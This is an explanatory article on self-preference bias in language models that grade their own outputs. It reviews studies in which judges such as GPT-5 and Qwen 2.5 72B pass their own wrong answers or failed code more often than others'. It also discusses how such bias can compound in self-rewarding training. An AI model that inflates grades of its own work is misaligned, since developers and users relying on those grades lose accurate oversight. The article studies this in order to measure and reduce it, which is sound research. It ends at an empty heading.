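# Self-preference bias when language models judge and reward their own outputs

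## How language models come to judge their own work

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes by predicting how a text continues. Its writing is hard to check because a summary or a travel blog post, unlike a sum, has no single right answer, and human graders are slow and expensive. So developers often give the question and the answer to a language model and ask for a grade, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The grading model is the judge, and the model that wrote the answer is the generator. They are often the same model, and the developer may then use the grades to train it further. Self-preference bias is the tendency of a judge to favour its own text unfairly.

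### From predicted words to verdicts

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In a toy example from *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), a model given "The Sun also" assigns a probability of 0.88 to "rises", 0.04 to "sets" and 0.02 to "burns". If the text is "The Sun is" instead, the probability of "rises" drops to 0.001 and "shining" gets 0.45. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities for the next one.

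The same procedure works on text that the model did not write. The model assigns a probability to each token of a finished sentence in turn, and the product of these probabilities is the chance that the model would have written exactly that sentence. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, is calculated from the same probabilities. A model's own output tends to be fairly likely because the model used those probabilities to choose the tokens.

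A language model needs only a set of instructions to act as a judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares three common formats for these instructions. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In direct assessment, it scores a single answer on a numerical scale. In rubric-based evaluation, it checks an answer against a list of yes/no criteria, such as "no commas", and the score is the share of criteria met.

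Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) established the practice of using language models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They pointed out that pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, while sixty make 1,770. Single scores scale better, but they can miss small differences and may shift when the developer changes the judge. Rubrics are more detailed, and developers now use them for both benchmarks and training rewards.

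In any of these formats, the judge may be given a correct answer to compare with. A judge without one is called reference-free, and it can do badly even on questions it is able to solve. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 cases it judged a wrong answer to be correct. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and put its solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 in 20. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem on its own but was misled by the wrong answer in the prompt.

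A judge model's verdict is a predicted token. Suppose the instructions end with "The answer is:" and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.36, with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.60 and 0.40, so the judge has chosen A with 60% confidence. For a numerical score, if the model puts 0.2 on "3", 0.5 on "4" and 0.3 on "5", the weighted average is 4.1. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses both methods. *G-Eval* (2023) had already used the weighted average to get finer scores, and *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) still does. Researchers studying bias can use these probabilities to detect a slight preference even when the judge would print the same digit every time.

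### Why judges get both orders

Judges are also influenced by the order in which answers appear. To measure this position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing two answers of similar quality, and then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in only 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first 75% of the time. This is a hard test, since people could not always tell the answers apart either. But reversals were also common when Panickssery and colleagues had models compare news summaries from different authors. Swapping the order reversed the preference of GPT-4 in 25% of cases, of GPT-3.5 in 58%, and of Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, in 89%. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found position bias in recent judges that handle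 images as well as text, though some were much more robust than others.

The usual way to correct for the order of the answers is to ask the judge twice, swapping them the second time. Panickssery and colleagues average the judge's confidence over the two orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times, and otherwise call it a tie.

Asking the judge twice, with the order of the items swapped, stops position from favoring one side, but it can also make a real bias look small. In an example from *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), a judge picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the model-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. Over both orders, it chooses the model-written text in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of cases. A result of 58% looks like a mild preference, but the underlying preference might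 be as strong as 90%.

### What counts as self-preference

Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts from other models and from people. They deliberately use "self" to mean only that the same underlying model wrote and graded the text. The term does not imply that the model has any notion of itself or knows the text is its own. Distinguishing its own text from others' is a separate ability, self-recognition, and a model could have either without the other.

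Under this definition, self-preference may be deserved. Harmful self-preference is the narrower case in which the judge favours its own text even though that text is worse or wrong. Usage varies, so it helps to check which sense an author means. Pombal and colleagues, for instance, include unfairness in their definition, which describes judges that "unjustly and systematically" favour their own outputs.

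Zheng and colleagues gave the effect an early name, "self-enhancement bias", which they borrowed from social psychology. They had six models answer 80 questions and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They then calculated each model's average win rate against the others, excluding ties, according to the human voters and according to each model acting as judge. Compared with the human votes, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

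Zheng and colleagues did not conclude from these numbers that models favour themselves, though the numbers have long been cited as evidence that they do. The judges also favoured some models other than themselves, and the data were limited and the differences small, so the researchers wrote that their study could not determine whether the bias existed. They added that a better study would be hard because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. A judge can also favour a particular author while agreeing well with people overall, as GPT-4 did. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that GPT-4 agreed with the human experts in 85% of cases, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%.

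Besides self-preference, a model's higher win rate for its own answers can come from at least three things, which are better answers, leniency towards everyone, or favouring any text written by a model. An invented example shows how these can combine. Model A judges answers to the same 100 questions from itself, an unrelated model B and human writers, without seeing the answer key. To keep the example simple, model A accepts every right answer, but it also accepts some wrong ones.

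| Who wrote the answers | Right | Wrong | Wrong but accepted | Total accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (the judge) | 70 | 30 | 15 | 85 | 50% |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 15 | 65 | 30% |
| Human writers | 50 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 10% |

A real difference in quality can look like self-preference bias, but it can also hide it. For example, model A accepts 20 more of its own answers than of model B's, which matches the 20 more it got right, even though it accepts 50% of its own wrong answers and only 30% of model B's. The totals don't show this bias because model A gave fewer wrong answers than model B.

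The 50% would not be evidence of self-preference if the judge also accepted half of everyone else's mistakes. To account for such leniency, Pombal and colleagues divide the judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on those of unrelated models. They leave out models of the same family (models from one developer and line) because a judge may favour those too. In the example, the ratio is 50/30, or about 1.7, where 1 would mean no self-preference. A comparison with the human writers would have given a ratio of 5, but a factor of 3 in that comes from the judge's leniency toward model-written answers in general, which is not specific to model A.

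This general liking appears in experiments. Laurito and colleagues took 109 products from a shopping site and asked models to recommend one of two listings for the same product, one with a human-written description and one with a description by GPT-4. When the descriptions came from one of their prompts, GPT-4 chose the listing with its own description 88% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that GPT-4 especially favors its own writing, because Llama 3 70B, from Meta, chose GPT-4's version 89% of the time, and Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, chose it 95% of the time.

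Research assistants who did not know which text was which chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 28% of the time, so these were probably not better in the sense that a human shopper would care about. The assistants chose GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers 60% of the time, so some of the models' preference for those abstracts may reflect their quality. The human sample was small, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary.

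Even the ratio of 1.7 in the invented example might arise without the model preferring its own style. A reader commenting on the forum version of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* observed that grading an answer implicitly means answering the question again and comparing the two answers. Two runs of one model tend to agree more than two different models do, so a model that got the question wrong is likely to get it wrong again as judge and mark the mistake correct. This does the same harm to someone relying on the grade as a stylistic preference would, but the remedy would be different.

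### From grades to training

Biased grades mislead readers when they appear on a leaderboard, and they change the model when they are used in training. A verdict on two answers can be used directly in a common training method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO takes pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and adjusts the model so that the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures the change against a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it stood at the start, which keeps the model from drifting too far. It adjusts the model most on the pairs that the model currently has most firmly in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues had human preferences in mind, but the calculation is the same whether a person or a model marked the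 answers, and whether or not the marks are right.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on preference data it produced itself. The model, built on Llama 2 70B, first received some training on human-written examples. It then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They paired the best and worst answers, unless the scores were equal, and used DPO to train the model on the pairs. The updated model then wrote and judged new answers. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Earlier methods kept the grader fixed while the writer trained, which Yuan and colleagues saw as a limit on improvement. They wanted the grader to improve along with the writer, and they reported that it did.

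Their grading instructions say an answer can earn its third point whether or not it seems to come from an AI assistant, but for the fourth it must be "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". A good answer in another voice would struggle to score above three. The developers wrote this preference into the prompt, but a preference in the judge's own probabilities would affect the training pairs in the same way without being written down.

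Two other methods use a model's judgments of model-written text. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to written principles, and trained on the rewrites. They then had a feedback model choose the less harmful of two answers, "(A)" or "(B)", and turned its token probabilities into a reward for further training. The second method, self-refinement, does not change the model's weights. In *Self-Refine*, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), one model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it, for up to four rounds.

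In training loops, a judge's consistent biases matter more than its random errors. Over thousands of pairs, much of the random error would cancel out, but a consistent bias keeps making the answers it favors more likely. In self-rewarding training, the model that has learned the bias is also the next judge. *G-Eval* warned in 2023 that a preference for model-written text could lead to "self-reinforcement" if such scores were used as a reward, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) likewise emphasizes what happens once an optimizer is attached to a biased judge. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained for too long. Their models began to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

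A language model may overrate its own answers because they mostly consist of text to which it assigns a high probability. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that judges built on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 overrated sentences that were probable under the model and underrated improbable ones, compared with human scores. When the reward rises in a loop like that of Yuan and colleagues, the answers may have improved, or they may have become more probable under the model.

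## Tests against answer keys and matched controls

An answer key shows which of two answers is right, so it can separate deserved self-preference from the harmful kind. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used three tests with answer keys. MATH500 consists of 500 maths problems. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge, and they sampled 1,000 of these. MBPP+ consists of tasks that require short Python programs, which a computer marks by running them.

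Eleven models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families acted as judges. They had between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and the usual measure of its size). Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from the very small Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Earlier studies had often given different judges different opponents, which makes the judges hard to compare because one that faces only weak opponents should prefer its own answers more often. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

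### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues defined two measures, both limited to questions where exactly one of the two answers is right. The legitimate self-preference ratio measures how often the judge's own answer is right when the judge picks it. The harmful self-preference propensity measures how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong. Both are averages over the seven opponents.

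Models that solved more problems were also better at picking the right answer when judging. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. Stronger models also picked their own answers more often, and the answers they picked were usually right. When Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer on MATH500, that answer was the right one 97.3% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still picked it 86.2% of the time on MATH500, 73.5% on MMLU and 62.7% on MBPP+.

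A judge can consistently favour its own wrong answers and still be accurate overall, because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Against Mistral 7B on MATH500, Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer every time that answer was the wrong one, yet its accuracy as a judge was 98.8%. A judge that always voted for itself without reading the answers would also look accurate, and more so the better it was at maths. Every pair in the study included the judge's own answer, so the correlation between solving and judging is partly built in and doesn't show that a strong solver is a good judge of other models' work.

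The 86.2% average is also less reliable than it looks. Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer 100% of the time against five weaker opponents, but only 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Weak opponents rarely solve a problem that Qwen 2.5 72B gets wrong, so the 100% figures come from few cases. Each still counts as much in the average as the figure for GPT-4o.

Even if the 86% figure were reliable, it would not prove that the judge favours its own text. A model that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote it.

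### Another model's mistake as a control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took a question that the judge got wrong and an opponent got right, and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also got the question wrong, kept the opponent's answer the same, and asked the judge again. A vote for the wrong answer in this second comparison could not be self-preference, because neither answer was the judge's own.

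For each question, the measure is a subtraction:

surplus = s(own wrong answer, right answer) − s(other model's wrong answer, same right answer)

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer in the brackets, averaged over both orders. If several other models got the question wrong, Roytburg and colleagues averaged over those models. They then averaged the surplus over all questions and tested whether the mean was above zero.

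Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 60%, and for other models' wrong answers to the same questions with a probability of 50%. A study without the control would report 60%, but only 10 points of that would be self-preference, because the judge votes for wrong answers with a probability of 50% even when another model wrote them.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the setups of four earlier studies, including that of Chen, Wei and colleagues. They used 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. Where a dataset had no answer key, other language models decided which answer was worse. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On MATH500, 7 of the 11 judges favored their own mistakes no more than other models' mistakes.

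The results for individual judges vary a great deal, as this selection shows. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions without an answer key.

| Judge and dataset | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Surplus after the control (points) | Number of worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 |
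| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 | 324 |

On MMLU, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B kept about a third of their measured effect, well above the average of a tenth. The reported 89.6% reduction matches a simple average of the percentage reductions for each judge and dataset, excluding two sets of news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100% because the judge favored other models' mistakes more than its own. Counting them as 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

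The remaining surplus was statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with about three expected by chance. The MATH500 result for Qwen 2.5 72B is significant, but it is based on only 20 wrong answers, so the size of the surplus there is uncertain.

The control is fair only if the other model's answer is about as bad as the judge's own, but an answer key shows only that both are wrong. The match is looser on open-ended tasks, where both answers are known only to be worse than the opponent's. This may explain an odd result on the news summaries taken from the study by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 favored the other models' inferior summaries about 20 points more than its own inferior ones. Those models included DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both newer than GPT-4, and their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

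A judge may also prefer its own mistake because it makes the same one again while grading. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only models that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tests with answer keys, Qwen 2.5 72B still had a surplus of 7.9 points and Llama 3.3 70B had one of 13.5 points. These two judges seem to respond to something in their own answers besides the conclusion, perhaps the wording or the steps.

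In another check, they kept only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Qwen 2.5 72B again had a surplus of 7.9 points, but Llama 3.3 70B's surplus fell to 2.1 points with a standard error of 3.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for Llama 3.3 70B therefore depends on which models it is compared with. Leaving out models from the judge's own family made little difference to the overall results.

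The surplus measures only favouritism, but people who rely on the grades also need them to be accurate. If a judge backs its own wrong answers 60% of the time and other models' wrong answers 50% of the time, the surplus is only 10 points, but the grades are still bad. This matters most in self-rewarding training, where the judge sees only its own answers and an error counted in the 50 points that the control removes does as much damage as one counted in the remaining 10.

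### Gold judgments for open-ended questions

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used "gold judgments", the combined votes of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which was under test. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to its own outputs minus the share that those outputs win under the gold judgments. They took 500 items each from AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and a set of German-to-English translations.

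Subtracting the gold judges' score can reverse the conclusion about a model's bias. Qwen 2.5 72B awarded itself 52.3% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, but the gold judges gave it 54.5%, so by their standard it underrated itself. Llama gave Qwen 50.0% on the same answers, and a comparison with that score alone would have suggested that Qwen mildly favored itself.

A difference between two totals can also hide errors that cancel out. A judge whose answers deserve to win 60 of 100 comparisons might recognise 50 of those wins, miss 10, and award itself 10 of the 40 comparisons it should have lost. Its total would be 60 and its DBG score zero, even though it had turned a quarter of its losses into wins. Roytburg and colleagues make the same point algebraically by writing the score as unearned credit minus unrecognised merit.

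Chen, Wang and colleagues found that small models were far more biased than large ones. With Llama 3.1 70B as the opponent, Qwen 2.5 0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen 2.5 14B had a score of 2.1. This seems to contradict Chen, Wei and colleagues, who found that harmful self-preference rose with ability.

Guessing explains much of the disagreement. A very weak model's answers should win very few comparisons, but if it picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers half the time. That produces a DBG score of more than 40 points without any self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues reran their control on the answers and votes that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released. Qwen 2.5 0.5B chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers equally often. The larger models did favour themselves, although they made fewer mistakes. Against the same opponent,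 the 7B model chose its own inferior answers 3.3 points more often than other models' inferior answers, and the gap was 9.2 points for the 14B model and 11.9 for the 32B.

The gold judges are imperfect too. Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The people preferred the larger model 63% of the time and the gold judges 66%, but they agreed on only 74 of the pairs. A DBG score of 2 points corresponds to about ten answers out of 500, so a score that small is weak evidence about any one model. The large scores, such as those of the smallest models, are too big to be explained by the gold judges' errors.

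Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. When they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of raw Llama 3.1 8B, the version not yet trained as an assistant, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. In another experiment, they trained raw versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same conversations. The resulting models scored 2.1 and 1.1, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that the developers had trained separately. Style and training data both seem to matter, though neither change removed the bias completely. The DBG score mixes favouritism with poor judging, so it is unclear which of the two the changes reduced.

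### Judging one criterion at a time

In all three of these studies, the judge chose between two answers. Pombal and colleagues instead tested rubric-based evaluation, using 12 newer judges, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Two of their benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. The first, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions about the form of the answer. The second uses 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They turned each of the problems' 5,685 hidden tests into a criterion, so the judge had to work out whether a program would pass each test.

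The main measure is the ratio of error rates from the invented example in the introduction, except that an error here means marking a failed criterion as passed. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most of the differences were small and only two were statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20.

| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failures marked as passed | Unrelated models' failures marked as passed | Ratio | Difference (points) |
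|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 16.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 19.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −1.3 |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku both passed 38% of their own failures. Their ratios differ so much because GPT-5 passed only 1.9% of other models' failures. With a denominator that small, a rise to 3.8% would have halved GPT-5's ratio from 20 to 10 without any change in how it treated its own code. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the bias does. But GPT-5 also has the largest percentage-point gap of all 12 judges between the pass rates for its own failures and for others', so the bias is not an artefact of the division.

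GPT-5's mistakes may also be harder to spot, since its programs passed 94% of the tests and the remaining failures are likely to be subtle. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 in the comparison with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 7.1 with GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 with Qwen 3 235B. Each ratio is based on 209 to 247 tests, and the uncertainty is wide (3.1 to 12.8 for the comparison with Claude). Difficulty therefore accounts for much of the ratio of 20, but GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own failures several times as often as those of comparable models.

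This resembles the control that Roytburg and colleagues used and has the same weakness. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5 as judge may overlook only the kind of mistake it made itself. The effect on LiveCodeBench also persisted in a separate check of the open models that compared answers of similar perplexity.

Rubrics seem to reduce self-preference. On IFEval, it was much stronger when judges compared two answers side by side than when they used a rubric or gave a single score. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when the two appear together.

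#### Medical conversations

HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. Many of the criteria are subjective, such as whether the tone is suitable. There is no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models from different families as the reference. GPT-5 wrongly gave itself credit on 8.3% of the criteria that the reference marked as unmet, compared with 5.4% for unrelated models, a ratio of 1.54. Several judges, including both Llama models, had ratios below 1.

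To measure the effect on benchmark scores, the researchers subtracted the reference score from each judge's score for each model, then removed the judge's average leniency. After this adjustment, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100, while Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high and GPT-5 12.5 points too low. GPT-5 leads Gemma 3 4B by about 23 points under the reference, but the two are almost level when Gemma 3 4B is the judge. Not all of that change is self-preference, since Gemma 3 4B is a weak judge that makes many other errors. GPT-5's self-preference would not have changed its rank here because it was already well ahead, but 4.6 points could easily decide the order of two models with close scores.

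Using a panel of models as the reference probably hides some of the bias, because the panel includes a model from every judge's family. When Pombal and colleagues left out the judge's own family, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. Judges also favoured themselves more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on other criteria, although the estimate for communication is very imprecise.

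### Committees of judges

A committee can limit the effect of one judge's bias because the other members can outvote it. Pombal and colleagues formed a committee from the largest judge in each of five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude) and took the majority verdict. On LiveCodeBench, the committee passed GPT-5's failed outputs 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models, down from 20 times when GPT-5 judged alone. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, where self-preference was already weaker, the committee did not reduce it by a statistically significant amount for any member.

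Outvoting works only if the other judges make different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues examined tests that all 12 models had failed, where any "pass" verdict is an error. If the judges erred independently, their agreement on these tests would score about 0, the level expected by chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed somewhat more than that, scoring 0.15 on LiveCodeBench and 0.31 on IFEval. The same problem affects the gold judgments of Chen, Wang and colleagues and the HealthBench reference, since both also come from committees.

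For ordinary grading, a mixed committee is a useful precaution where one judge is badly biased, though it requires several verdicts instead of one. Those verdicts are still models' opinions, not an answer key. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference fell when they dropped the criteria on which judges disagreed most. This takes little extra work once a committee has voted, but it removes some of the hardest things to judge from the benchmark.

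### Reasoning before the verdict

In most of these tests, the judge answered immediately. Developers can instead ask it to reason step by step before answering, or use a model trained to produce long reasoning. The four studies had conflicting results on whether reasoning reduces self-preference.

| Study | What it measured | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B choosing its own wrong answer, MATH500 | 56.9% | 19.3% |
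| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 32B choosing its own wrong answer, MMLU | 76.0% | 57.1% |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 32B, probability of voting for its own wrong answer, MMLU | 67.6% | 69.3% |
| Roytburg and colleagues | The same judge's surplus after the control, MMLU | 17.1 points | 10.3 points |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, surplus after the control, MATH500 | 9.4 points | 18.9 points |
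| Pombal and colleagues | GPT-5, ratio on IFEval, low and high effort | 1.71 | 1.60 |
| Pombal and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, ratio on IFEval, default and high effort | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | DBG score on AlpacaEval, Qwen 2.5 32B and a version trained to reason | 2.6 points | 4.8 points |

The results conflict partly because the measures differ. Chen, Wei and colleagues counted how often a judge wrongly sided with itself, and reasoning can lower that number simply by making the judge more accurate. The surplus and the ratio compare a judge's errors on its own answers with its errors on others' answers, so neither has to improve if reasoning reduces both kinds of error equally. At high effort, for example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose from about 1 to 1.6, meaning that it made fewer mistakes overall while the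 remaining ones favoured its own answers more.

The difference in measures cannot explain all of the disagreement, however. For Qwen 2.5 32B on MMLU, the same quantity fell by 19 points in Chen, Wei and colleagues' tests but hardly moved in Roytburg and colleagues'. Roytburg and colleagues also had very different numbers of wrong answers in their tests with and without reasoning (102 and 24 for Qwen 2.5 32B on MATH500), so theirs is not a clean before-and-after comparison. They describe the benefit of reasoning as inconsistent and report a rise on MMLU, but in their results the surplus fell for all five judges on MMLU and for four of five on MBPP+. On MATH500, it rose for three of the five.

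In the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues, reasoning helped most on maths and programming. On MBPP+, Qwen 2.5 32B chose its own wrong program 50.2% of the time without reasoning and 30.1% with it, and a version trained for long reasoning did so 5.4% of the time. On MMLU, the same three figures were 76.0%, 57.1% and 55.9%. A judge can rework a sum or trace a program line by line, but reasoning helps less when the judge does not know a fact. The figures for long reasoning need some caution because they come from a different model judging a different set of its own mistakes.

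## Panels in which every model judges every other

A judge that favours its own mistakes over other models' mistakes may be responding to features of its own text alone, of its model family's text, or of all model-written text. If it favours only its own text, any other model can replace it as the judge. If it favours its family's text, the replacement has to come from another developer. If all models overrate model-written text, replacing the judge with another model does not help.

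Researchers separate these cases with a crossed design, in which every model in a group writes answers and every model judges them. The results fill a table with one row for each judge and one column for each generator. The diagonal cells contain each judge's judgments of its own text or its family's.

### What a cell is made of

The score in each cell is a sum of four parts:

score = overall average + judge's leniency + generator's quality + extra for this pair

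Suppose the average score in the table is 60 out of 100. Model A scores answers 5 points higher than the average judge does, and the judges on average score model A's answers 10 points above the table's average. Model A's expected score for itself is then 75. If it gives itself 79, the extra is 4 points. Self-preference appears as positive extras along the diagonal, where each model judges itself.

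"Quality" here means only what the judges agree on. If every judge overrates the same style, that style counts as quality, and the error cannot be detected from the models' scores of one another alone.

### Preference for the family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) fills in such a table for four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, the families' answers formed six pairs, and a judge from each family judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 × 6 × 2 × 4). No judge scored text it had written, so the study measures preference for the family rather than for the judge's own text.

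In each comparison, the preferred answer received one point. If the judge declared a tie or changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, each answer received half a point. A judge's "support" for a family is the average score it gave that family's answers. Because the two scores in each comparison add up to one, each judge's support for the four families must average 0.5.

The obvious way to look for bias is to compare, within a judge's row, its support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks unbiased.

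| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference along the row | Difference down the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. Reading down a column keeps the answers the same and changes only the judge. Qwen's and Yi's answers each got 0.076 more support from their own model than from the other judges. The difference in answer quality had hidden Yi's bias and exaggerated Qwen's.

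Let q be the quality of a family's answers and e the extra score they get from the family's own judge, both measured from the average. The diagonal cell is then 0.5 + q + e. The row has to average 0.5, so its other three cells average 0.5 − (q + e)/3, and the row difference, the diagonal cell minus that average, is 4/3 × (q + e). Every cell in the column contains the same q, so q cancels and the column difference is 4/3 × e. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the families' measured ability had a correlation of 0.95 with the row differences and −0.24 with the column differences.

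The average of the four differences is 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points, whichever way one reads the table, because the quality terms cancel out across families. The row comparison is misleading only when it is used to identify which family is biased. After the correction, the lifts range from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and all four are statistically significant. They are not fully independent, because a judge that gives its own family more has to give the others less, which raises the other families' lifts. This effect is small, since a judge that favoured its own family by 9 points would add only 1 point to each of the other lifts.

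A Gemma judge might also see real strengths in Gemma's answers that the other judges miss. To check this, two human annotators compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them, and they agreed on 266. Adding their verdicts to a statistical model of the judges' choices left the same-family effect almost unchanged. The annotators' agreement was only moderate, so this check could miss small differences in quality. The lift fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge and rose slightly when any other judge was removed.

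Here too, position bias probably makes the preference look smaller than it is. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs overall and in 78.8% for Gemma. A judge choosing at random would reverse only half its verdicts, so Gemma must often have chosen by position. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points, but this subset contains many more verdicts from Qwen than from Gemma, so it doesn't represent the panel fairly.

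A lift of 6.7 points could decide close contests. The median gap between neighbours in the top ten of the AlpacaEval leaderboard was 1.1 points, although its win rates are not quite the same quantity. When one judge in a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Family preference accounts for only part of that figure, because any change of judges would alter some verdicts. Awuni and colleagues also found that judges could predict their own family's text more easily, which may explain much of the lift.

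### A taste that all the models share

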